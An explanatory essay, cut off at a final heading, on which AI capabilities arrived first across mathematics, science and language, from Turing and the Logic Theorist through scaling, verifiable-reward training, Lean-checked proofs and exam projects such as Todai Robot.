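# Which AI capabilities scale first: predictions about mathematics, science and language

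## What it means for an AI capability to come first

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give dates, but many also predict the order in which machines will acquire abilities. Before 2020, people disagreed about whether mathematics, science or language would come first. One old argument held that language would come late because writing coherent text requires tracking context. A writer has to keep a usable record of who did what, where things are and what else the text has established, so that later sentences agree with earlier ones. For example, if a character locks her keys in the car on page one, she can't open her front door with them on page three unless someone has retrieved them.

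Events since 2020 seem to support both the view that language came first and the view that mathematics did. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that American readers could barely tell the model's short news articles from human ones, while it got only 9 to 10% of five-digit sums right. By late November 2026, AI systems had produced proofs of famous open problems, including, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about which came first, because they have different tasks in mind or different standards for how good a machine has to be before its ability counts.

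### Prediction, loss and scale

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "The capital of France is", a good language model puts most of its probability on "Paris". It learns this fact during training, which adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next in each training text.

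Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its surprise at that token is −log p, and the loss is the average surprise over the N tokens of a text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Surprise and loss are measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next, the surprises are 1 bit and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits per token.

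Scaling means adding parameters, data and computation while keeping the training recipe the same. GPT-3 is the standard example. Brown and colleagues used the recipe of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, with what they called "relatively straightforward scaling up", from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion.

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so forecasters could extrapolate it. After GPT-3 appeared, the essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the curves were not yet bending and that much larger models of the same simple kind would keep gaining abilities. But a loss curve doesn't show the order in which those abilities will appear. Gwern acknowledged that the standard scores would not have led anyone to expect GPT-3's comic writing, and the essay leaves open how to predict what emerges when. One likely reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums make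 up a tiny part of that text, so a model can lower its loss a good deal by writing smoother prose but hardly at all by carrying digits correctly.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Asked for 17 × 23, the model earns a reward for 391 and none for 381. The check can use a known answer, as here, or a program that verifies proofs. The method therefore needs tasks that a machine can mark, which are plentiful in mathematics but rare in essay-writing. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred hard problems whose answers are all integers or symbolic expressions, and notes that this format allows automatic grading and so also makes the problems suitable for reinforcement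 learning.

Scoring old forecasts requires distinguishing the effects of more scale from those of a new method. Suppose someone in 2020 expected AI to solve hard contest problems by 2026 because GPT-3's recipe would be enough at a thousand times the size. If a model trained with verifiable rewards then solves them in 2025, the forecaster was right about the date, but the explanation remains untested. Someone else may have thought machines were decades away because next-token prediction would never suffice. That person could be right about the method and badly wrong about the date. Strictly, the question of which capability *scales* first concerns a fixed recipe at growing size. Most forecasters were asking the looser question of which capability machines would acquire first by any method, which can have a different answer.

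### How good is good enough

"First" can mean first to rise above chance, first to match an ordinary competent person, or first to exceed the experts. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on word analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each question offered five choices, so guessing scores 20%, while the average college applicant scored 57%. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with only an instruction, 59.1% with one worked example and 65.2% with several. Whether it matched the average applicant therefore depended on whether it was given examples. None of these scores shows that it exceeded the experts, since a lexicographer would presumably get nearly every question right.

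Chance is an odd standard because it depends on the form of the question. Guessing gets one in five multiple-choice analogies right but practically no five-digit sums. GPT-3 was therefore far above chance when it got 9 to 10% of those sums right, though schoolchildren working on paper would have done better. On the yes-or-no question of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than a coin flip. GPT-3 had thus passed the lowest threshold in long addition but not in this elementary language task, even though machine prose began to pass for human that same year.

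Claims that a model can pass for human also need a closer look. Brown and colleagues showed around 80 people per model a set of articles of about 200 words and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Readers spotted the output of a deliberately bad model 86% of the time and GPT-3's 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) likewise found that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's text from human text in three domains, but also that they relied on surface features.

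The article that fooled the most people in Brown and colleagues' study, with only 12% of judgments correct, bears this out. It was about a split in the United Methodist Church. In the subtitle, which the researchers supplied, opponents of gay marriage leave to form their own denomination. In GPT-3's text, opponents of gay clergy win the vote and the losing side leaves, although the new church is the conservative one in the opening sentence. So a text can satisfy ordinary readers and still be inconsistent, within 200 words, about which side is leaving.

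The table gives one testable question for each of the three fields at each of the three thresholds. Other questions would also work.

| | Above chance | Level of an ordinary competent person | Beyond the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Does the model pick the right meaning of a word more often than a guesser? | Do ordinary readers take its short articles for human work? | Do good editors prefer its book-length writing to that of the best authors? |
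| Mathematics | Does it get any long sums right? | Does it calculate as reliably as an adult with pencil and paper? | Does it prove statements that specialists have tried and failed to prove? |
| Science | Does it beat guessing on a multiple-choice science test? | Would it pass a school science exam? | Does it find an explanation that specialists had missed and that experiments then confirm? |

On these questions, language led mathematics at the level of the ordinary person in 2020, because AI models could write passable short news articles but could not do long sums. At the level beyond experts, the answer for mathematics has been "yes" since 2026. Passable news articles, however many, cannot show whether the answer at that level is also "yes" for language or science.

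### Four kinds of mathematical task

Mathematics includes very different kinds of tasks. Setters write competition problems for timed contests, knowing that each has a short solution by familiar methods. The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. The proof takes one line, because any common divisor of the numerator and denominator must also divide 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4), which equals 1.

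Abouzaid and colleagues, a group of eleven mathematicians, call such contest questions an artificial domain, remote from the creative work of researchers. To test AI systems better, they collected ten research-level problems. These are problems that arose in somebody's research and that the people who set them have solved, but without publishing the solution. The solutions must be unpublished because current systems search the literature so well that nobody could otherwise tell whether a system had solved a problem or looked up the answer.

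One of the ten questions is about networks of dots joined by lines. If every dot is given a number, the squared differences across the lines add up to a total. A set of dots is ε-light if, whatever the numbers, the lines between dots in the set contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every network, for every ε between 0 and 1, contains an ε-light set with at least a fraction cε of all its dots. All ten questions have known proofs of roughly five pages or less, and many of them would be too small to publish on their own.

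An open problem is a stated problem that nobody is known to have solved. The cycle double cover conjecture was an open problem for about half a century. According to the conjecture, in any network that stays connected when any single line is cut, one can choose closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July 2026, as Howlett reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026).

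Open-ended research includes choosing the question, building the concepts and explaining the result, as well as solving a problem somebody has posed. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it, but first William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. The setters of the ten First Proof questions say the questions test only the last and best-specified stage of such work.

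The four kinds are not strictly ordered by difficulty. A problem is open if no one has solved it, which may be because generations have failed at it or because few people have tried. Some problems that look very hard have short proofs, as the cycle double cover conjecture did, to the surprise of the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon. A system might therefore settle a well-known open problem while still failing at many of the lemmas that working mathematicians prove every month.

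This is also why a tally of solved problems should include the number of problems attempted. Without that number, readers can't calculate a success rate. First Proof had ten problems, but most claims about open problems don't include a total. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that people announce successes, keep quiet about failures, and frequently don't disclose the number of attempts.

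### What a Lean check establishes

Several of the 2026 results came with a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The checkers also confirm that the file adds no axioms and never uses "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in the proof. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical error, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

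However, *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks the proof, not whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, types "some" instead of "every". Lean will accept a one-line proof (4 = 2 + 2), but it won't be a proof of the conjecture.

Real errors are harder to see. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists omitted assumptions, added conditions, reversed implications and weakened conclusions among the ways a machine translation into Lean can differ from the original claim. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), some valid proofs assumed a structure that the intended theorem was supposed to derive. Asking the AI to check is not enough. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three faulty target statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review.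 The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples and found that the statements themselves were wrong.

Even when the statement is right, the check covers only the Lean code, not the article that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, so the code compiled even though the written argument was still wrong.

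Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of an output by m + 4 derivatives of the input. The nearest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which is a weaker result, and its proof uses a somewhat different argument. The discrepancy is modest, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object to treating the code as a substitute for refereeing the paper.

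A successful check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. Five physicists examined another OpenAI proof, about the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

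The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. Two independent groups endorsed the code the next day. Accounts differ on whether outsiders had compared the formal statement with the real hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody had yet said they had, while Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reported that the verifiers had confirmed the match. Neither account suggests that Alpöge understands the whole argument.

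Tao separates the work on a solved problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest it, and adding the result to the field's standard theory. Lean speeds up verification. A formal proof of an open problem, if its formal statement matches the original problem, is therefore good evidence that a machine has surpassed experts at solving problems, but poor evidence about open-ended research, which includes explaining the result.

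## 1950–2010: why mathematics was expected before language

In 1950 no computer had proved a theorem or translated a sentence. Alan Turing (1950) closed *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether machines can think, by asking which intellectual fields machines should enter first. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give a machine the best available sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought people should try both.

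Turing had been less neutral two years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report unpublished in his lifetime. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the tasks he listed, but doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. He considered games and codebreaking more promising, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, because they needed little contact with the outside world.

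### Searching backwards for a proof

Work on abstract problems produced results quickly. In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* describes it as the first program designed to mimic human problem solving. The three tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive theorems of logic from a few axioms.

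The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. Suppose the goal is "p or not-p". The program searches its axioms and known theorems for one of the form "if A, then B" where B can be made to match the goal. One of the axioms is "if X or Y, then Y or X". Replacing X with not-p and Y with p turns the second half into "p or not-p", so proving the first half, "not-p or p", becomes the new goal. If it is already on the list of theorems, the proof is finished. If it isn't, the program searches for something that implies it, and so on. When several axioms match, the program has several new goals to pursue.

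Newell, Shaw and Simon tested their program, the Logic Theorist, on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38 of them. It also found a new proof of theorem 2.85. But people had already proved all 52, so the test was closer to textbook exercises than to research.

In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finished SAINT, a program that solved integrals symbolically, giving a formula and not just a number. It solved 84 of 86 test problems, most of them from MIT's first-year exams. SAINT tried substitutions much as a student does. Macsyma, an algebra system that an MIT group began in 1968, relied more on fixed procedures, which need little or no searching. Physicists and engineers used it for algebra too long to do by hand. *How will we do mathematics in 2030?* (Douglas, 2021) treats algebra systems as a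 broadly useful product of research on theorem proving, whose own early programs could solve only small problems.

By about 1970, machines were better than an ordinary competent person at symbolic calculation, but no program could write a coherent page of prose on a subject chosen by the reader. GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic fifty years later was a weakness of language models, since ordinary computers had been adding reliably all along.

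### Four predictions for 1967

Simon announced in a speech in November 1957 that there were now machines that think, learn and create. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
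- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

None of these came true by 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Most psychological theories never became programs, and the prediction about music is too vague to put a date on.

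When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the proof and the computer checked the cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, the prediction came true 29 years late, at almost the same time as the chess prediction.

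A result from May 2026 meets a stricter standard, 59 years later than predicted. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. A general-purpose OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians verified the argument. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

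Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech at the time. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that had published the speech offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions.

Simon and Newell expected computers to handle, "in a visible future", every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. This included work with language. Their examples of the ill-structured problems that machines would soon take on include an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is searching for words rather than numbers. Their list of four predictions gives a date for the theorem and doesn't mention language, so it is easy to misread as a forecast that mathematics would come first.

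### The case for mathematics first

The argument for expecting mathematics first rests on three features of the subject. Its rules are explicit, so a programmer can give a machine every permitted step. Its results can be checked, and Simon and Newell remarked that a simple algorithm could verify proofs, whereas their own program had to find them. It also requires no knowledge of the world, since a machine can prove "p or not-p" without having seen a physical object. The sick-leave policy has none of these advantages. No rulebook lists the sentences the executive may write, people can disagree about whether the result is good, and writing it takes some knowledge of illness, employees and what happens when a manager is too strict.

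All three claims are broadly true of formal proof, but they leave out the problem of choosing which step to take next. As early as 1950, Turing wrote that a logical system permits a very large number of steps at each stage, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both may be sound.

If a proof is twenty steps long and ten steps are possible at each stage, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so doubling the machine's speed wouldn't make up for even one. Douglas gives this exponential growth as the reason early theorem provers failed on larger problems. The General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's more ambitious successor to the Logic Theorist, could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in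 which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. But according to a summary from Taylor & Francis, it failed to scale up because of the same combinatorial explosion.

Newell and Simon knew that blind search was impractical. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 report on their program, describes how it relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, like those that people use. One is to work backwards from the goal, which avoids the countless true statements that have nothing to do with it. But mathematicians have thousands of such habits, most of them unwritten, for judging which lemma looks useful or when to abandon an approach. Machines therefore needed knowledge that the explicit rules of mathematics did not contain.

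Mathematics has explicit rules and checkable goals, and the checkable goals proved more valuable. A program that can check whether it has succeeded can in principle learn from its own attempts which steps tend to work, as models trained with verifiable rewards later did. Those who expected mathematics to come first were right that it had an advantage, but the programs of the 1960s could make little use of it.

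### The box in the pen

Some researchers were optimistic about language too. At the first conference on machine translation, Bar-Hillel (1952, *Mechanical Translation*) pointed out that machines could now solve differential equations in a split second, when this had recently seemed to require a gifted and highly trained brain. He asked whether they might also take over other work that people regarded as the privilege of intelligent minds.

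*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gave the best-known argument that machines could not take over translation. In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages use different words for the two. Every competent reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work that out.

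Bar-Hillel was arguing against the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of a word from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows things the text doesn't mention. The story doesn't give the size of a toy box, a playpen or a writing pen, but a reader knows these sizes and sees that only the playpen could hold the box. Even a whole book of context might not help if its author assumed, as authors do, that readers know how big a pen is.

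Rules about neighbouring words fail in the same way. A program that chooses the French word for a writing pen whenever "pen" occurs near "inkstand" will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would mean supplying a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly deserved discussion. In a certain sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them all, and no one had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

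He also warned that partial success did not mean the rest would be easy. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 81 renderings (3⁴) remain, but the remaining choices may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. He admitted that sentences requiring such knowledge might be rare in scientific texts, but as long as they sometimes occurred, a human editor would have to check the machine's output.

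Bar-Hillel (1962) was blunter, reporting that he and a growing minority of researchers were now quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific material. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with his critique.

Bar-Hillel was right about the knowledge a reader needs to understand the sentence, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write it down. A language model trained to predict text about toys, playpens and ink can learn to assign one reading a higher probability than the other, without anyone entering the dimensions of a pen. This approach is statistical, and a section of his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, criticised what he saw as the overestimation of statistics.

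His argument also differs from the later one that writers of coherent text must track context. The story about John is four sentences long, so understanding it takes almost no memory. It is difficult because of what the reader must already know. A machine with that knowledge could still lose track, over a hundred pages, of where John found his box.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

By the 1980s programs could play good chess, while robots struggled to cross a cluttered room. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

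His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and they feel effortless because most of the work is unconscious. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it, so it seems harder than it is.

Moravec's explanation gives no clear answer for language. Talking is effortless, like seeing, but it is also very recent in evolutionary terms, like abstract thought. His examples concerned perception and movement, and producing text requires neither. Language might still seem bound to come late, since small children talk without effort and most adults never learn to prove theorems. Steven Pinker drew roughly this lesson in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he listed answering a question, recognising a face and walking across a room as things a four-year-old can do that are very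 hard to engineer.

Moravec's paradox is a reason not to use human effort to predict the order in which machines will acquire abilities. It doesn't imply that whatever people find hard will be easy for machines. Chess and Go are both difficult for people, but computers didn't beat the best Go players until almost twenty years after Deep Blue's victory at chess. Proving new theorems was hard for both people and machines throughout this period.

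### A robot scientist

Science seemed to require mathematical reasoning, knowledge of the world and the ability to do physical experiments. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them itself. Biologists had not identified the genes behind some of the enzymes that drive chemical reactions in yeast. Adam had a formal model of yeast metabolism and access to databases of genes. For an enzyme without a known gene, it looked up genes that produced the same kind of enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for similar ones, treating each match as a hypothesis. To test a hypothesis, Adam grew yeast strains that lacked the suspected gene with various nutrients and measured whether they grew differently from normal yeast.

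Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its data supported 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers confirmed some of its conclusions with their own experiments. They also found strong existing evidence in the literature for six of the 20, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete.

By 2009 a machine, Adam, had discovered something new about nature, years before any machine could write a passable news article about it. But Adam worked in an area of biology that resembled mathematics. King's team had written the background knowledge in a formal language, and the program could list the possible hypotheses and check them automatically against growth measurements. People had chosen the question, built the model and decided what would count as an answer, so Adam's success is weak evidence about how soon machines would do open-ended scientific research.

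### Gowers's short golden age

Gowers made the most specific forecast about research mathematics in a 2000 essay with a section called "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?". He expected computers to become helpful assistants first, doing the boring parts of research while people contributed the deep ideas. He thought this golden age was "unlikely to last for long", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Within the century, he expected computers to prove theorems well enough to transform pure mathematics completely, leaving mathematicians to learn to use the machines and find interesting applications for them. By 2026, the forecast had begun to come true, and Gowers was reporting mixed feelings.

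In April of that year, Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) announced in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* that the golden age was beginning. They had worked on a question from 1982 about networks of dots and lines that contain neither s dots all joined to one another nor t dots with no lines between them, but in which adding or removing any line creates one of these patterns. Only a few examples were known. Using a search program and code written by ChatGPT-5.1 Pro, the team found nine examples for s = 4. With some steering towards the more promising ideas, the model then found a general pattern, but it couldn't prove that the pattern always worked. A later version, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, produced a proof with essentially no human guidance, and another AI system turned a detailed version of the proof into over 1,000 lines of Lean.

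*About some ways to work in mathematics* (2013), a post on an anonymous blog, fiercely criticizes Gowers's forecast. It reports that Gowers considered mathematicians easier to imitate than people doing other tasks, and that he expected success from programs that reason like people, not from a massive search like Deep Blue's. The blogger objected that Gowers discussed only proving theorems and never inventing definitions or noticing analogies, which the blogger thought mattered more. The blogger expected computers to win eventually only in the "Hungarian" style of combinatorics associated with Erdős, where a nearly exhaustive search could replace insight.

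The problem that the model solved in May 2026 was indeed one of Erdős's. But the model solved it with class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for entirely different purposes, so the blogger was more accurate about the field than about the method.

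## 2011–2019: what surveys and exam projects said about the order

Gowers's forecast was one mathematician's opinion, but Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed many machine-learning researchers on similar questions in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied were similar in seniority, citations and country of origin to a sample of those who didn't.

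The survey covered 32 milestones, and a random subset of 24 to 52 respondents judged each one. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Others gave the chance of success within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the number of years at which the average curve reached 50%. The table shows five milestones in slightly shortened wording.

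| Milestone | People asked | Years from 2016 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent but unskilled bilingual, for most types of text and most popular languages | 42 | 8 (2024) | Roughly on time for everyday text in the major languages. "Most types of text" is hard to check. |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 (2026) | Early. Chatbots could do this within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. |
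| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 27 | 33 (2049) | No acknowledged case, so the forecast is still open. |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates | 45 | 33.8 (2050) | Probably decades early. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school pupils, in 2025. |
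| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including choosing the theorems | 31 | 43.4 (2059) | Partly done by 2026. Gowers judged one AI proof good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, but people had posed the problem. |

The respondents expected machines to write a good school essay 24 years before matching the best Putnam entrants and 34 years before doing research mathematics. Turing had guessed the opposite order in 1948. The respondents were right that writing would come first, but they were far too pessimistic about mathematics.

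Their answers don't put all language before all mathematics. The predicted dates for the bestseller and the Putnam are less than a year apart, too small a difference to matter when only 27 people judged one and 45 the other. The novel may have seemed so much harder than the essay because it has to hold together over hundreds of pages rather than two or three. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, and respondents may have been thinking of the talent and luck a bestseller needs.

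One milestone resembled science. It required a program to run experiments in a virtual world and write down the differential equations that govern it. The median estimate was 14.8 years, later than for the essay but much earlier than for the Putnam. This is a very tidy kind of science, since the virtual world obeys exact laws and experiments there require almost no resources.

The forecast dates are not very reliable. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 45 years. They asked others a nearly equivalent question, when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast reached 50% in 122 years. The order of the milestones is probably more reliable than the dates because the same method produced all of them, although different people judged each one.

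In late 2019, a few months before GPT-3, another team repeated the survey. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, and respondents as a group gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

### A program sits Japanese university entrance exams

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics started a project called "Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo?", or Todai Robot for short. The plan was for a program to get high marks on the national entrance test by 2016 and pass the university's own, harder exam by 2021. *The Limits of AI*, an article about the project, reports that project leader Noriko Arai mainly wanted to find out what AI could not do.

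Exams suited this purpose because each subject posed a different problem for AI. Yusuke Miyao, who worked on the project, said in NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) that subjects differed more in the kind of problem they posed than in difficulty. When several teams worked on the same subject, the best result counted as the program's score.

The National Institute of Informatics reported the results of the 2016 practice test in *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). The deviation scores are marks rescaled so that the average candidate gets 50 and each standard deviation above the average adds 10 points.

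| Subject (maximum) | Program | National average | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World history (100) | 77 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Physics (100) | 62 | 45.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 70 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 59 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Japanese history (100) | 52 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| English, written (200) | 95 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| Japanese (200) | 96 | 96.8 | 49.7 |
| English, listening (50) | 14 | 26.3 | 36.2 |

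The overall deviation score was 57.1, which was high enough for at least an 80% chance of admission to some department at 535 of Japan's 756 universities, but too low for the University of Tokyo.

The program scored higher in mathematics and physics than in either language subject, as the old argument would predict. But it struggled to read even the mathematics and physics questions, and people helped it. To solve a mathematics problem, it first had to turn the Japanese text into formulas, and the researchers repaired some of these translations by hand, adding missing dictionary entries and settling ambiguities. Without the repairs, it would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper, below the national average on both. In physics, people translated all the questions.

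The program did best in world history, which consists almost entirely of text. Many of the questions are about facts, which a program can look up without understanding much. It also wrote history essays by finding sentences in textbooks and Wikipedia, arranging them and polishing the result. In 2015 it scored 9 out of 26 on a long essay for which students averaged 4.3. On a different practice exam in 2016, it scored 3 out of 20, while students averaged 4.6. This method can do well when the question matches what is in the books, but it can't check whether the sentences it selects together answer the question.

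The program's best mathematics result came on a written practice paper for the University of Tokyo's science applicants. This time, without human help with the translation, it solved four of the six problems completely and left the other two blank, scoring 80 out of 120. Students averaged 30.8, and the program's deviation score was 76.2.

Nagoya University and National Institute of Informatics' *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016) explains the method. A language component worked out what each sentence meant, including whether it stated a condition or asked a question, and combined the sentences into one formal problem. A solver then applied quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement about some unknown number with an equivalent one that doesn't mention that number. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + ax + 1 = 0" becomes "a² ≥ 4". The technique works for any problem about real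 numbers that can be expressed with polynomial equations and inequalities, and the team had extended it to some problems with sines and cosines.

On that paper, the program far outscored the average applicant to Japan's most selective university. But it worked only on problems that the language component could translate and the solver could handle, so its score depended heavily on which problems came up. The previous year, even with some human help, its deviation score was only 44.3 on a similar paper from another exam company.

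In 2016, the project gave up on passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, cite a news report that attributed this partly to the difficulty of building a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". *From LSAT* (2021) also attributes it to difficulty with reading comprehension that depends on common sense, and discusses a similar Chinese project.

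Arai had meanwhile begun to wonder how well her program's human rivals could read. She tested students on pairs of sentences such as these:

- In 1639, the shogunate expelled the Portuguese and ordered the daimyo (regional lords) to guard the coasts.
- In 1639, the Portuguese were expelled and the shogunate was ordered by the daimyo to guard the coasts.

Only 57% of junior high school students recognized that these differ in meaning, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Beating the average student on an exam is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds.

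Reading scores soon rose anyway. In 2019 researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, continuing the English part of the project, scored 185 out of 200 on that year's written English test, a deviation score of 64.1. They used XLNet, a neural network trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. XLNet alone scored 154. The rest came from methods for particular question types, such as a pronunciation dictionary and a large set of automatically generated practice questions about which sentence doesn't belong in a passage. Leaflets, charts and everyday conversations remained difficult. Still, a general method had raised English scores from average to well above average in three years without Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia.

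### School science as a language task

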